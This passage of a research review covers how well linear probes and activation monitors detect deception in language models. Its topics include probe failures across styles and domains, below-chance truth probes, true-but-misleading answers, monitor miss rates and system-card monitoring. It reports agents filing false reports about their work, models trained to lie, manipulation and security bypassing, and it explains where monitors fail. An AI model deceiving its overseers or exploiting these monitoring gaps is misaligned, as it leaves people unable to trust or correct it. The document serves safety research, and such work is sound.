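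Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 on clean data but fell sharply when the style of the text changed. Training on varied styles restored it to about 0.98, even on styles not in the training data, so the failure came from narrow training data, not a lack of information in the activations. The probes also failed to transfer between domains, and a single direction reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80.

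The forum post reports similar problems with probes trained on one of role-play, insider trading or sandbagging and tested on the other two. The average AUROC over 30 tests was 0.468. Probes trained on role-play ranked the sandbagging replies mostly backwards in all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. Reversing the scores would help, but an operator would need labeled sandbagging examples to know to do so.

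Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also trained a probe on role-play and tested it on sandbagging. Their probe reached an AUROC of 0.606 on Llama-3.1-8B, while the forum post reports 0.157 for the same model. They used layer 15, about halfway through the model, while the post's probe used an earlier layer. This difference may explain why their probe transferred weakly and the post's was reversed.

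Yoo and Skapars also showed that better directions exist. They divided the role-play activations into principal components and used labeled examples from the new scenario to find the components that helped most there. With 8 to 15 components, a probe fitted only to role-play reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on sandbagging and 0.93 on insider-trading reports, where the ordinary role-play probe had scored 0.71. When a language model instead chose the components without those labels, using descriptions of what they seemed to represent, AUROC was 0.88 on the reports but only 0.66 on sandbagging. The activations contain a signal that transfers, but it is difficult to find without examples of the target deception. Yoo and Skapars did not test whether removing these components changes the model's behavior.

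Natarajan and colleagues suggest using different probes for different kinds of deception. They wrote instruction pairs for 16 types, including bluffing, concealment and outright lying, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The general honest-or-dishonest probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative reached 0.721, and choosing the best specialized probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The largest gain came from a probe for dishonesty under pressure, which raised the AUROC on MASK questions about known facts from 0.374 to 0.697.

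The 0.797 figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the probes by their test scores. The probe that scored best on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for a randomly chosen probe, so the differences between probes are not all luck. The researchers also created new examples of each type of deception, and the matching probe beat the general one on 12 of the 16 types. A developer who knows which type to expect can therefore do somewhat better than one who wants a universal detector.

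High transfer scores can be misleading too. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject detected lies about others with a perfect AUROC in all six tests. But the lies about every subject came from the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probes may have learned the template.

### When a truth probe scores below chance

Some monitors flag a model's statement as deceptive when a truth probe scores it as false. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the choice of training examples can make a probe score far below chance on a deceptive model, so such a score does not by itself show that the model has suppressed the truth.

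In this experiment, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model's task is to tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. If the probe trains only on conversations with allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so the labels cannot determine which of the two the probe learns. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposite, so any score that ranks the required answers correctly ranks the true bits backwards, and its AUROCs for the two add up to 1. Negation causes similar reversals in truth probes.

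Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until, in every test, it lied to rivals about a bit stated in its prompt. A probe fitted to conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels. It does show that the truth remained decodable, but the probe may have decoded only a copy of the bit from the prompt.

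Retraining a probe for each condition can be similarly misleading. Jayabahu varied the system prompt of an unchanged Llama-3.1-8B. Under one version of the prompt, a new probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.080 on conversations with rivals, while a probe trained under the standard prompt scored 0.986 on those same conversations. Both probes scored perfectly on held-out conversations with allies.

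### Deception without lying

A speaker can also mislead with true statements. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) gives the example of the American court case Bronston v. United States. When asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, Bronston answered that his company had once had one in Zurich. This was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had a personal account. Smith and colleagues had suggested that detecting statements the speaker knows are false would catch all strategic deception, but Berger objects that this would miss answers like Bronston's.

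Berger wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false answer, and a true but misleading answer. For example, the misleading answer to a question about what hippos eat was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. When the prompt included two examples and an instruction to deceive without lying, Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading answer 74 times, Llama-3.1-8B chose it 67 times, and Mistral-7B chose it only 22 times.

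Berger then trained truth probes on other statements and applied them to all three kinds of answer. In one version, Berger trained and tested the probes on single statements. In the other, a question came before each statement, as in a conversation. The table shows the percentage of each kind of answer that the probes classified as false.

| Model | Text | False answers | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
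|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | statements | 83.5 | 53.6 | 22.7 |
| Llama | conversations | 83.5 | 74.2 | 7.2 |
| Gemma | statements | 83.5 | 47.4 | 17.5 |
| Gemma | conversations | 80.4 | 63.9 | 5.2 |
| Mistral | statements | 79.4 | 56.7 | 27.8 |
| Mistral | conversations | 64.9 | 82.5 | 18.6 |

With single statements, the probes caught far more lies than misleading truths. Berger suggests that training on conversations helps because falsehoods are easier to recognize as deceptive there. But the test answers also changed between the two versions. Without the question about hippos, a sentence about predators is true and not misleading. The probes still classified about half of these sentences as false, which suggests that they detect something besides truth. In a conversation, the same sentence fails to answer the question, so a probe that responds to irrelevant answers could flag it without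 detecting deception.

In the probe experiment, Berger wrote the answers and the models only processed them. The results therefore concern how activations respond to misleading text, not whether a probe can detect when a model is choosing to mislead.

### Whether a monitor needs a cause

A deception probe could still work as a monitor if it tracked a direction in the activations that reliably accompanies deception, whether or not the model uses that direction. Smith and colleagues allow that the signal could be a side product of deception. They compare this to interrogation, which works to some extent because people are often stressed when they lie, although lying does not require stress.

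This is correct for monitoring. A monitor needs a reliable correlation, which an operator can measure without intervening on the model if the test cases resemble those in deployment.

False reports by agents come close to meeting this condition. Zhang and colleagues gave nine models simulated everyday tasks with pressures such as conflicting orders, corrupted files or threats to replace the agent. An honest reply was always possible. An automated judge compared each final report with the record of what the agent had seen and done, and found misleading reports in 424 of the 4,080 runs it could decide. The rate ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge assessed behavior, not intent, but a user who wants to know whether an agent deleted their emails may not care whether a false report was intentional. A developer can collect more such cases and retrain the probe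 whenever the agent changes.

Even here, the probe for false claims was less useful than its AUROC of 0.979 suggests. With its threshold set to flag 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 18.9% of the 37 runs with false claims. At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. These false-positive rates are per turn, and the agents took 16 turns on average. If errors were independent, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of harmless 16-turn runs, and a 5% rate about 56%.

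Catching all 37 cases also leaves the monitor's true miss rate uncertain. If a monitor catches all n independent test cases, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, which is 8% for 37 cases. To support a claim that it misses fewer than 1%, a developer would need about 300 cases with no misses, all drawn from the situations where the monitor will be used.

Safety researchers worry most about a model deceiving its developers for a goal of its own, but they have few convincing examples of this. Most of the examples in probe studies come from prompts that instruct the model to deceive or give it a character with a motive. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests deception with and without such instructions, which at least allows the two to be compared. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can currently test whether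 probes trained on simple cases work on strategic deception, though they do not claim that the probes will fail.

Evidence that a model uses the signal a probe detects matters when representative test cases are missing. If the signal is only a by-product, the model may deceive in a new situation without producing it. Smith and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that looks up every reply in a huge table. Some of the stored replies could be deceptive, but nothing in the lookup would distinguish them from the rest. If interventions in many different scenarios showed that a model stops misleading people when a particular internal state changes, that would give some reason to expect the same state when the model deceives in a new scenario. It would not prove this, because the model could have another way of misleading people.

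### Activation monitoring in system cards

Developers already use activations to monitor for deception. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning. According to a summary of the card, *White-Box Interpretability*, an automated system flagged transcripts in which selected sparse autoencoder (SAE) features were active at or above their 99th percentile. This resembles linear probing, except that the SAE learns its features without labels and someone interprets them afterwards.

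The search found episodes of strategic manipulation and of bypassing security. In one case, a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. The label describes the kind of text in which the feature is usually active, so it does not establish that the model felt guilty or meant to mislead anyone. A percentile threshold flags some transcripts even if none contains deception, so a flag is a reason to read the transcript. Anthropic continued this kind of monitoring with Claude Opus 4.7, using features for concepts including deception.

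Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging and no long-horizon strategic deception. It also reports that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, since it more often complies when a system prompt tells it to say things it knows are untrue. Such deception on request is easy to count because it is easy to provoke. Finding no strategic deception is reassuring only to the extent that the monitoring would catch it, which is very hard to estimate without confirmed examples.

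Further training can also change what a feature does. *A necessity check for linear safety probes* quotes the Mythos Preview card's finding that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A developer who has shown that a feature influences deceptive behavior would therefore need to repeat the test on each new version of the model.
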